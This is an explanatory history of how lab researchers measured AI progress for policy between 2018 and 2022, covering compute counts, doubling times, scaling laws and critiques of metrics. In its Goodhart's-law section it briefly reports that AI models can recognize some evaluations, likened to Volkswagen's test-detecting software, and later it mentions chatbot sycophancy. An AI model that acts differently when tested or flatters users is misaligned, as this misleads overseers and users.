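# How researchers at AI labs measured AI progress for policy, 2018–2022

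## The people, the teams and the units of measurement

Between 2018 and 2022, a small group of researchers tried to measure how fast artificial intelligence was progressing and to get governments to use the measurements. Most worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT. In the winter of 2020–21, many of them left to start a competitor, Anthropic. They counted the arithmetic operations used to train well-known AI systems, tracked how much less computation it took to repeat an old result, and fitted curves to predict how well larger systems would perform. Understanding their work requires about a dozen terms, most of which come from the practice of training neural networks.

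### How training works and how to count it

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The size of a model is its number of parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is noise. The computer runs a batch of training examples through the network (the forward pass) and compares the output with the right answer, which for a language model is the next word in the text. The average size of the error is the loss. A second calculation, the backward pass, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and the program shifts each one slightly in that direction. It then repeats the process with the next batch. OpenAI's post *AI and Compute* (2018) reports that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was trained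 on 1.2 million pictures, each of which went through the network 90 times.

Engineers watch the loss to see whether training is working, but it means little to anyone else. Researchers compare systems in terms outsiders can follow by using benchmarks, which are fixed tests with published scores. AlexNet became famous for its results on ImageNet, a test of naming the objects in photographs. In 2018, Jack Clark of OpenAI told Congress in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* that accuracy on this kind of task had risen from about 85 percent in 2012 to around 98 percent in 2017. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, but the score on a particular benchmark can stay near zero through much of that growth and then jump. Researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones don't, and it couldn't have been predicted from the trend among the smaller ones.

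Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. (Confusingly, chip makers use the near-identical "FLOPS" for operations per second, which is a speed. A FLOP count is an amount of work done, like miles driven.) The totals are enormous, so OpenAI's researchers preferred a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day: 10^15 operations a second, kept up for a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

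1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. A machine sustaining 10^15 operations a second would do that in just under eight minutes. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues found that the trend line for the largest models had reached about 8 × 10^23 FLOP by 2022, which would take the same machine around 25 years.

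The OpenAI researchers measured the compute used to train a single model rather than, for example, the size of the biggest data center. They thought this figure was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are, and that it was much easier to quantify than data or new ideas. It excludes inference, the computation used later to run the finished model, and normally covers only the final training run, not the failed attempts before it.

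The number of operations used in training doesn't measure how well the engineers used them. Algorithmic efficiency measures this by how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured it in OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* (2020). They compared adjusting compute for algorithmic efficiency to correcting dollars for inflation, since a given amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

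A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data and training compute. It is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and engineers can extend the line to estimate the loss of a model that hasn't been built. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), likened the three quantities to ingredients in a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits the yield from the others. A fixed amount of compute can train a big model on little data or a small model on a lot, and compute-optimal training uses the split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss.

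In AI policy, a compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. People who write about AI for governments distinguish measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about AI, from monitoring, which means doing so continuously.

### Doubling times

Most of the headline results in this field are doubling times, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Dividing twelve by the doubling time in months gives the number of doublings a year, and raising 2 to that power gives the yearly growth factor. *AI and Compute* is famous for a doubling time of 3.4 months, which is about 3.5 doublings a year, or about elevenfold yearly growth.

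| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | A trend with this doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4× | 5.7× | Moore's law |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 13× | Algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet, 2012–2019 (OpenAI) |
| 10 months | 2.3× | 64× | Compute of the largest models, 2015–2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) |
| 6 months | 4× | about 1,000× | Compute of notable models, 2010–2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) |
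| 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 200,000× | Compute of well-known results, 2012–2018 (OpenAI) |

Doubling times of six months and 3.4 months sound similarly fast, but the five-year column shows that the resulting growth differs by a factor of 200. Researchers looking at overlapping sets of systems have published both figures.

### What existed before 2018

Moore's law is the model for these measurements. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a steady rate, now usually given as once every two years. Hernandez and Brown noted that a chip of 1965 had 64 transistors and that the processor in an iPhone 11 has 8.5 billion. That is 27 doublings in 54 years, which matches the two-year rate. Hernandez thought that anyone in the 1960s who knew the trend would last could have predicted the internet and the smartphone from it.

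Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the compute used to train milestone AI systems doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, close to the rate of chip improvement described by Moore's law. While the two rates stayed close, there was little reason to track AI's use of compute separately.

People did track test scores. In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, launched a project to measure AI progress. Announcing it on Slashdot, Peter Eckersley asked what the ratio of hype to real progress was. EFF said its motive was policy. Its staff wanted to know which kinds of AI they should start engaging with on legal, political and safety grounds, and no single place had the numbers. The project's public notebook, Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), divided the field into problems, such as reading comprehension,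 attached one or more metrics to each, and listed the scores that particular systems had reached and when. It also tagged some problems by how well people do at them, from things most capable humans can do to things no human organization can do.

The notebook is a good snapshot of AI in 2017. Software played most Atari games better than people did. The best system from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence got about 61 percent on elementary-school science questions without diagrams. Writing a program from a description in ordinary language was "presently a very unsolved problem". But the notebook had no updates after 2017, so it never became monitoring in the sense above.

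Eckersley and Nasser had built partly on a collection of progress measurements that Jack Clark and Miles Brundage had put together. They also drew on *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, an earlier study by Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on how quickly AI might advance. In the notebook's acknowledgments, they also thank Dario Amodei. Several of these people were at OpenAI or would soon be.

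The AI Index, a Stanford-based project to collect data on the field, began the same year with Clark on its steering committee, as MIT IDE reported. Its first edition, *The 2017 AI Index Report*, covered technical performance and the volume of activity (conference attendance, venture capital). By the start of 2018 there were several attempts to record what AI systems could do, and the OpenAI researchers added a measure of the inputs used to build them.

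### Two teams at OpenAI

Clark ran the policy side. He had been a technology reporter, and CSET describes him as the world's only neural network reporter during his time at Bloomberg. He joined OpenAI in 2016, testified to Congress in April 2018 as its strategy and communications director, and was policy director by February 2019. In a podcast interview that month, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he described himself as a translator. The interview took place on the day OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. He estimated that he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers and others. He also wrote a weekly newsletter, Import AI, in his spare time.

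Brundage joined the Policy team in 2018 from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later led policy research. Just before the move, he was first author on a widely read report on the malicious use of AI. Girish Sastry, another OpenAI researcher, led the work to extend the compute data back to 1959.

A team called Foresight, which OpenAI counted among its safety teams, did most of the measuring. Hernandez was a research scientist there. Before that he was an early data scientist at Twitch, the video-streaming company, and then advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on forecasting. In a 2020 interview, Koehler, Wiblin and Harris's *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, he said Foresight tried to understand the science underlying machine learning and the large trends in it. Its members were mostly former physicists, who in his words "just want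 to understand things". He said others in the field mainly chase the top score on a benchmark.

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish wrote Foresight's more mathematical papers. Kaplan was a theoretical physicist with a post at Johns Hopkins University, and the best-known scaling laws are named after him. McCandlish led a 2018 study of how many processors can usefully share one training run. Dario Amodei, who had trained in biophysics, co-wrote the scaling-laws paper, McCandlish's study and *AI and Compute*, and became OpenAI's vice president of research.

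Hernandez also told Koehler and colleagues that Foresight's members answered the policy staff's technical questions and tried to produce examples of good measurement that officials might copy. He thought governments could take over some of the work, but that the rest needed so much expertise that a lab would have to do it and hand over the results. He acknowledged the numbers' limits and called AI progress one of the fuzziest things he had ever tried to measure.

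### The move to Anthropic

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Amodei was leaving after nearly five years, and that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. This was Anthropic, which started at the beginning of 2021. In *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), AI Business counted at least eleven people who had made the move by June 2021. They included Amodei's sister Daniela, formerly OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. Amodei became chief executive, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown were co-founders, and Hernandez followed. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it listed scaling laws and "AI & Compute" among its team's earlier research.

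Deep Ganguli of Anthropic was first author of the 2022 paper on predictability and surprise. His co-authors included several people who had worked together before, namely Hernandez, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and Clark, but not Brundage or Sastry. Brundage stayed at OpenAI until October 2024, when, Fortune (2024) reported, he complained that limits on what he could publish were becoming more restrictive. He now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, according to CNAS. Clark is still at Anthropic, where he heads the Anthropic Institute, its in-house research group on how AI affects society.

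From 2018 to 2022, the people telling governments how fast AI was progressing were employees, and in several cases founders, of companies trying to advance it. They also had daily experience of training large models and access to the hardware, which outsiders lacked.

### The main publications in order

- June 2017: EFF opens its notebook of AI benchmark results.
- Late 2017: The AI Index publishes its first annual report.
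- April 2018: Clark asks a House subcommittee for government measurement of AI.
- May 2018: Amodei and Hernandez publish *AI and Compute*, on the growth of training compute since 2012.
- December 2018: McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei publish *How AI Training Scales*, on spreading one training run over many processors.
- November 2019: Sastry and colleagues add data for 1959–2012 to *AI and Compute*.
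- January 2020: Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues publish *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.
- April 2020: Brundage and many co-authors propose ways for AI developers to make their claims checkable.
- May 2020: Hernandez and Brown publish *AI and Efficiency*, on the falling compute cost of a fixed result.
- August 2021: Jess Whittlestone and Clark publish *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*.
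- February 2022: Sevilla and colleagues, working outside the labs, publish a larger dataset on training compute.
- June 2022: Ganguli and colleagues present their paper on predictable loss and unpredictable abilities at a conference in Seoul.

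## Why lab policy staff thought measurement would improve policy

Clark, Hernandez and their colleagues believed that better numbers about AI would lead governments to make better decisions. AI research produces plenty of numbers, such as test scores and compute totals, which show trends when plotted by year. Officials who follow these trends can see some changes coming, and can then act earlier and less forcefully than if they were caught by surprise.

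Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made the fullest case for measurement in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They pointed out that governments already use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads. For AI, governments mostly convened experts from time to time, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and haphazard. They gave facial recognition as one example of the resulting harm. Computer vision had been improving on public benchmarks for years before companies sold it widely, so an official watching the scores could have ordered audits for bias before the products spread.

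### What they said the numbers were for

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* ends with an appeal to policymakers. It says that past trends can't show how long the growth in compute will last, but that a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability is enough reason to start addressing safety and malicious use. It calls foresight "essential to responsible policymaking".

A month later, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman put measurement first among his recommendations to two House subcommittees, in a statement titled *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*. He said established figures in the field were calming fears of human-level AI by calling it unfathomably far off. He recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution", and more spending on finding out where the field was and how fast it was moving. He also hoped measurement would help diplomacy, because each government that measured AI would employ specialists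 with a reason to talk to their counterparts abroad.

In June 2019 Clark asked Congress for a publicly funded AI equivalent of a weather forecasting service. He distrusted intuition about AI progress because people struggle to grasp what a 300,000-fold increase in compute implies. Moore's law, which he took as a doubling every 18 months, would have given a 12-fold increase over the same period.

Hernandez wanted to settle a kind of argument he described to Koehler and colleagues, in which some people claimed that AI was the most important technology anyone was working on, while others considered speculation unscientific and would discuss only what AI could already do. Both groups could use a measured trend, since it records the past and a forecaster can extend it. He also found that most people accepted an extended trend line, with some idea of what might stop it, more easily than the verdict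 of a panel of expert forecasters.

Hernandez came to forecasting partly through Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. Whittlestone and Clark cite the same book for their definition of measurement as reducing uncertainty. Even a rough number meets that definition if it reduces an official's uncertainty.

OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* said policy would benefit from "a greater focus on the measurement and assessment of AI systems". It said its results on the growth of compute suggested that governments should pay for computing at universities, so that academics could check and extend industry's work. It also said its efficiency figures could help officials judge what AI would cost to deploy and how that cost would change.

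### Does each step follow?

Much more data was available on AI research than on AI products and their use. AI researchers published their scores, usually in papers anyone could read, but companies were less open about products. Clark told Congress in 2018 that firms developing self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret. A year later he reported that the AI Index had spent over two years trying to collect data on which AI systems were in use, and had found only fragments. People often learned that a government agency used AI mainly through a vendor's press release, a news story or a leak. An official who wanted to know how AI was affecting the public would have had to rely largely on research data.

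Compute is the easiest measure to track over time, because an addition performed in 1959 counts the same as one performed in 2018. Test scores are harder to track over long periods because researchers abandon a test once it becomes easy, as Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) noted in *Measurement in AI Policy*, their report on a Stanford workshop of more than 150 experts. The longest and cleanest trends therefore describe inputs to AI, such as compute, although officials mostly care about the results.

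The step from trend to foresight was the weakest. Hernandez's model was Moore's law. People at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could look at a computer that filled a warehouse and draw a curve showing when one would fit on a desk at a price ordinary people would pay. From there, it was easy to predict that many people would buy one. In 2018, nobody had a similar rule for what ten times more training compute would allow an AI system to do. Hernandez acknowledged this, telling Koehler and colleagues that the compute measurement "should be in your arguments somehow", but that it wasn't clear where. It had only modestly raised his expectations of faster progress, and he accepted that if growth in compute had been driving progress, an end to that growth would slow it down. The scaling laws of 2020 were an attempt to supply part of such a rule, and Whittlestone and Clark cited them as a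 sign that some progress was predictable.

At Brockman's hearing, Representative Lipinski asked why Brockman seemed to think AI was developing faster than the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, had indicated (IPWatchdog, 2018). Brockman answered that the compute in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months. The figure was meant for this use, and it gave Lipinski firmer evidence than one expert's impression. But it didn't settle the disagreement, because Lipinski had asked about the pace of AI and compute is only one input to AI progress.

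Some policies, most clearly university funding, follow from the trend without any forecast of what AI will do. "I want academics to have particle accelerators too," Hernandez said, comparing large computing clusters to the machines physicists share. For harder decisions, he recommended choosing a "decision boundary", the probability at which one would act, before arguing about the forecast. An official who would act on a 1 percent chance of some outcome doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 5 percent or 20. Without a boundary, officials can treat every new measurement as a reason to wait for the next one. Measurement is also easy for an AI company to support, because it doesn't restrict anything by itself.

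The evidence that measurement changes behavior is better when the measurement identifies who is responsible for a problem. Whittlestone and Clark described Gender Shades, a 2018 audit which found that commercial computer-vision systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its system. In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems for similar disparities. Jacob Steinhardt's *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* gives a similar example from climate policy. Satellites can now trace methane leaks to individual operators, who repair major leaks within days of detection. Steinhardt contrasts this with the long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, which informs strategy but doesn't identify individual emitters. OpenAI's compute trend was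 closer to the carbon dioxide record. Governments could use it to see that the whole field was speeding up, but it didn't identify a problem for any particular company to fix.

### Why they thought a lab should do it

Hernandez thought that experts' time was the scarcest resource in forecasting and that an AI lab was the best place to get it. At OpenAI he worked alongside the experts.

Lab staff could also fill gaps in the public record, since many papers leave out details needed to estimate training compute. *AI and Compute* confirmed most of its estimates with the researchers who had built the systems, some of which were OpenAI's own. When OpenAI's staff had to guess how much of a chip's rated speed a training run had used, they relied on their own experience and usually assumed a third.

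Lab policy staff also thought officials would listen to them. Hernandez said the team wrote its blog posts for an audience that included every decision-maker in the world. Staff could then present a result to officials directly, as Clark and Brockman did by testifying. But in his 2018 testimony, Clark told members of Congress that, however well-meaning he and the other witnesses were, the surest way to a correct view was to learn about the subject themselves.

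### Objections to governing by numbers

One worry about any metric is that people focus on what they can count. *AI and Compute* used compute partly because it was easy to count. Hernandez raised a version of this objection against his own field. He thought the best argument that AI progress was slow was that researchers mostly measured it on problems that weren't the most important. His example was sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a system needs to learn. Game-playing systems often practiced for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes, and a rising compute trend could hide a lack of progress on sample efficiency.

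The natural response is to measure more things, and Hernandez did. Once he had a good measure of compute, he looked for a measure of algorithms, and that work became *AI and Efficiency*. The post also called for measuring AI's effects on society, but none of the four Foresight publications he discussed with Koehler and colleagues tried to measure them.

Benchmarks often don't test what people say they test. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that researchers had come to treat ImageNet, and a set of language tests called GLUE, as measures of general ability, which no fixed collection of examples can be. According to Mishra and colleagues, Christopher Potts had made a related complaint at the Stanford workshop, saying that systems with high scores on narrow tasks often failed when the examples were made even mildly adversarial.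 Mohsen Bayati, another speaker, thought the gap between good scores and performance in real conditions was a major reason why hospitals and clinics had been slow to adopt methods with promising published results.

This criticism doesn't apply to a count of operations, which isn't a test of ability, but it does apply to the lab staff's other evidence. Clark and Brockman both cited image-recognition scores to Congress, and the efficiency study measures the computation needed to reach AlexNet's score on ImageNet. Clark did warn the House in 2019 that image-recognition systems could do worse on people and products unlike those in their training data. He said the phrase "good enough" should always prompt the question "for whom?"

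The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how they are being assessed start working on the metric instead of what it stands for. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) applies this to AI oversight and compares the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that recognized an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. AI models can now recognize some evaluations without anyone programming them to. Scores can also mislead without any cheating, because test questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, as OpenAI disclosed had happened with several standard benchmarks and GPT-4. A high score may then reflect familiarity with the questions.

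In 2020 Hernandez suggested that his efficiency figure might be more reliable than most because nobody, himself included, had tried to improve it. Researchers had been trying to improve accuracy, and the drop in compute needed to reach AlexNet's level was a side effect. Yet *AI and Efficiency* also announced that OpenAI would publicly track efficiency records and credit the people who set them. VentureBeat led its story with the plan. If many researchers had taken part, they would have been trying to improve the figure, and Hernandez's reason for trusting it would no longer have applied.

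Gasser and colleagues recommend that governments use several measures that can be checked against one another, set an expiry date for each, and study how a metric fails before replacing it. Total compute is less exposed to Goodhart's problem than a test score, because inflating it is expensive. But if a law attaches duties to a particular level of compute, developers have a reason to stay just below it.

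The last objection concerns who chooses what to measure. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments didn't build their own capacity, companies would probably pay for measurement that served "narrow commercial interests". They also feared that without government involvement, industry would capture the standards for assessing AI and "mark their own work". Clark was by then at Anthropic. The year before, Mishra and colleagues had thanked Google, OpenAI and McKinsey, among others, for sponsoring the AI Index. Even an accurate measurement can benefit its makers' friends and suppliers. Hernandez remarked that the head of a chip company such as Nvidia could show investors the compute graph as proof of demand.

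Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should set the objectives and keep the core data themselves. For figures that labs had already published, the better safeguard was that others could redo the calculations. OpenAI published worked examples of its compute estimates, and Sevilla and colleagues later found slower growth in compute using a larger set of systems.

### What they thought later

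Clark has continued to argue that measurement would improve policy. In his handbook chapter *Technical Observatories for Better AI Governance*, Clark (2023) starts from the premise that "good governance depends on good information" and warns that most governments' ability to understand AI was declining while companies deployed it widely. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* urged American policymakers to invest in NIST, which it presented as a simpler step than creating a new regulator or pausing development. Hernandez moved on to other work, and was focused on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, by the time he appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

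Clark (2026) discussed Steinhardt's essay in *Import AI 446* and gave a mixed verdict on the results of measurement so far. He thought it had shown people how fast AI was moving, and credited ImageNet and, more recently, a chart by the evaluator METR of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He also thought that tests for harmful sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, were beginning to change incentives. But he thought governments would need more before they could intervene directly, including cheap ways to test AI agents, audits that protect companies' private information, and better accounting of compute, which OpenAI had begun counting nearly eight years earlier.

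Data on AI in use is also still scarce. According to Gasser and colleagues, NIST reported in March 2026 that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated, but that monitoring after release remained underdeveloped and lacked even a settled vocabulary. Clark described the same gap to Congress in 2018.

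## OpenAI's "AI and Compute": counting the computation behind famous results

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's *AI and Compute* on 16 May 2018. The short blog post centers on a chart of fifteen well-known AI systems, plotted by date and the number of operations used to train them. The vertical axis is logarithmic, and the points climb roughly along a straight line. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, training compute rose by a factor of about 300,000.

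Amodei and Hernandez named three drivers of AI progress: algorithms, data and compute. They picked compute because they could count it, and they measured it as the number of operations used to train a single model. That number reflects both the hardware and the researchers' skill in using it. The speed of a single chip would have missed the biggest change, which was that researchers were learning to use many chips at once. The capacity of the largest data center could have overstated the compute that one model can use, because chips working on the same model have to keep exchanging results, and past a certain number the extra ones add little.

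### Counting AlexNet twice

Amodei and Hernandez wanted to count the operations the chips actually performed, rather than how many they could have performed at top speed. They counted low-precision operations the same as high-precision ones and ignored ensembles, in which researchers train several models and combine their answers.

When a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted directly. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying a number by a parameter and adding the result to a running total. That pair is one "add-multiply", or 2 FLOP. The formula is

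training compute = add-multiplies per forward pass × 2 × 3 × training examples × passes through the data.

The 3 covers the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion add-multiplies to process one picture, so

0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million pictures × 90 passes ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP.

OpenAI's own total is slightly lower, at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably because the post prints rounded inputs.

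Many papers leave out the details this requires but do mention the hardware. AlexNet's creators wrote that training took five to six days on two GTX 580s. These are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that also suit neural networks. Each has a rated speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second, or 0.00158 petaflop/s. Real programs run well below the rated speed, and OpenAI's usual assumption was 33 percent:

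2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

The two answers are about 7 percent apart. OpenAI published both calculations for four more systems:

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | GPU time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
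| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 |

The widest gap is about 40 percent, well within the factor of 2 to 3 that Amodei and Hernandez said they were aiming for. But OpenAI had inside knowledge of Deep Speech 2. Amodei was the paper's first author, and OpenAI assumed the chips had run at 50 percent of their rated speed instead of the standard 33 percent. The standard figure would have given about 0.16, roughly half the direct count. The GPU method can probably be off by about that much when nobody can ask the engineers.

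The least certain of the published estimates is for Google's Neural Machine Translation system of 2016. OpenAI estimated from GPU time that training the version in the paper took about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. Google's production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data but went through it once instead of ten times, so its compute was 10 to 100 times higher. OpenAI used the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, as the multiplier and plotted the system at 79 petaflop/s-days.

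### From 3.5 months to 3.4

OpenAI's headline figure, a "more than 300,000x" increase in computation, depends on AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go and came out in October 2017. OpenAI published worked calculations for eleven other systems but not for AlphaGo Zero. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put AlphaGo Zero's computation at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Dividing that by AlexNet's 0.0058 gives about 320,000, which agrees with OpenAI's figure.

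A 320,000-fold rise is a little over 18 doublings. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are 61 months apart, so each doubling took about 3.3 months. OpenAI got its figure by fitting a line to the points on the chart, but the two endpoints alone give nearly the same answer. Even if AlphaGo Zero used only a third of the compute in Carey's figure, the doubling time would rise only to 3.7 months.

The post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the following day, preserves the original wording, including a caption that gives the fitted value as 3.43 months. The post also originally used an 18-month doubling period for Moore's law, which gave a 12-fold increase. OpenAI later changed the doubling time to 3.4 months and the Moore's law period to two years, which reduced the 12-fold increase to sevenfold. Both versions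 are still in circulation, and Brockman gave Congress the earlier one.

Chips got faster and cheaper during these years, but Amodei and Hernandez thought the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more of them in parallel and were willing to pay for it. They divided the history into four eras:

- **Before 2012:** Few researchers trained neural networks on GPUs at all.
- **2012 to 2014:** Most results used one to eight GPUs, for a total of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days.
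- **2014 to 2016:** Large projects used 10 to 100 faster GPUs, for 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. The usual method was to split each batch of examples among the chips, and the benefit of adding more chips soon shrank.
- **2016 to 2017:** Researchers found ways around that limit, at least for some applications.

In the last of these eras, researchers learned to train with much bigger batches. Neural Architecture Search trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, a job that divides easily among 800 GPUs. AlphaGo Zero used expert iteration, in which a program searches ahead for strong moves and a network learns to pick them without the search. It could also play huge numbers of practice games at the same time. Google had also built its own AI chips, called TPUs, and the connections between chips had improved.

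Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that the growth in training compute started in 2012 because AlexNet was the first neural network with abilities that made people want to keep raising their investment. He said the hardware already existed in gaming computers and in Google's and Amazon's cloud data centers, and a lab could switch it to AI research much faster than universities could train new PhDs. He described the machine that ran AlexNet as approximately "somebody's souped-up gaming rig".

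### Why it might continue, and why it might not

Amodei and Hernandez saw several reasons to expect more growth in computation. Startups were designing chips for AI, and some promised large gains in efficiency within a year or two. The gains from the new ways of using many chips could also multiply, since a lab could run an architecture search and train every candidate network on many chips at once.

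Companies could also spend much more on training. "AI and Compute" estimated that the hardware behind the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Companies were using most of their neural-network compute to run finished models, so they could switch those much larger fleets of chips to training or afford to buy new ones. Even an expensive training run was cheap compared with running a model at Google's scale. Hernandez later recalled that Google had calculated, around 2013 or 2014, that it would have to double its data centers to run its speech model if about a fifth of searches came in by voice.

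However, cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit their efficiency. The post describes the absolute limits as far away because the world spends a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But with tenfold growth every year and no fall in prices, a $5 million machine would become a $1 trillion machine in a little over five years. Carey analyzed the costs in more detail and estimated that the trend could last at most ten years.

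In "AI and Compute", Amodei and Hernandez concluded only that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". A month later, Brockman went further in his written testimony to Congress. "We expect this trend to continue," he said, citing more than 45 hardware startups. He expected room for substantial increases in compute every year for at least five years, but added that nobody knew whether this would be enough to produce AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

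### Adding the years since 1959

In November 2019 Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever added about ten older systems to the chart. The earliest is the perceptron of 1959, a very simple learning machine. Others include TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon, and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits. For these systems, training compute doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law. The chart therefore bends sharply at 2012, where the doubling time drops from about two years to 3.4 months.

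Sastry and his co-authors thought the slow early growth in computation probably reflected both the computers available and how much people were willing to spend on bigger experiments. They also used the addendum to argue for more public funding of academic AI research.

"AI and Compute" observes that AI's booms and busts, the busts being known as AI winters, seem to have had little effect on the compute used for training. The data can't really support that conclusion because they cover only systems that learn. As a footnote acknowledges, this leaves out expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules, which attracted substantial investment in that era, so a boom and bust in expert systems couldn't have appeared on the chart.

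The older estimates are also rough. Papers from that time often omit details of the computers, so the addendum's figures are meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. Compute that doubles every two years takes more than six years to grow tenfold, so growth could have stopped for several years without the estimates clearly showing it. The overall growth rate is more reliable, because doubling every two years for 53 years is a hundred-million-fold increase, and a tenfold error at either end changes the rate little.

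### How much depends on the choice of systems?

The 2018 chart included only results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information for an estimate. Selecting systems by compute, the same quantity the chart measures, makes sense for tracking the largest training runs, which is how the post describes its result. But it makes the slope a poor guide to how quickly compute was growing in ordinary AI research. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses a wider and longer record, puts compute growth for the most notable models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010, compared with more than tenfold a year in the OpenAI data. The need for enough information also excluded companies that kept their training details private.

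OpenAI didn't apply the compute condition very strictly, either. One of the fifteen systems is DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2013. OpenAI calculated that training it took 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about one two-hundredth of what AlexNet had used the year before. If OpenAI included DQN in the fit, such a low point near the left side of the chart would make the fitted line steeper.

Fifteen points aren't many, and the last two, AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, come from one line of work at one company. It's easy to test how much the end point matters by repeating the two-point calculation above with other systems at the end:

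| Last system | Doubling time since AlexNet |
|---|---|
| Google's translation system, September 2016, with OpenAI's 32-fold adjustment | 3.5 months |
| The same system without the adjustment | 5.5 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 3.3 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 4.9 months |

The GPT-3 row uses Alex Lyzhov's comparison, reported by Sevilla and colleagues, in which GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) argued that the trend had ended around when OpenAI published it. Every row shows growth much faster than Moore's law, so that part of OpenAI's finding is well supported. The exact doubling time of 3.4 months is much less reliable. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record-setting systems because a few outliers are likely to dominate the result. They attributed the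 gap between OpenAI's figure and their own slower one to OpenAI's small sample and its assumption of a single trend.

Amodei and Hernandez supplied the best evidence that famous results don't require a lot of compute. An appendix to their post lists six influential papers that used little:

| Paper | Date | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| *Attention Is All You Need* | June 2017 | 0.089 |
| Adam | December 2014 | under 0.0007 |
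| *Learning to Align and Translate* | September 2014 | 0.018 |
| GANs | June 2014 | under 0.006 |
| Word2Vec | October 2013 | under 0.00045 |
| Variational autoencoders | December 2013 | under 0.0000055 |

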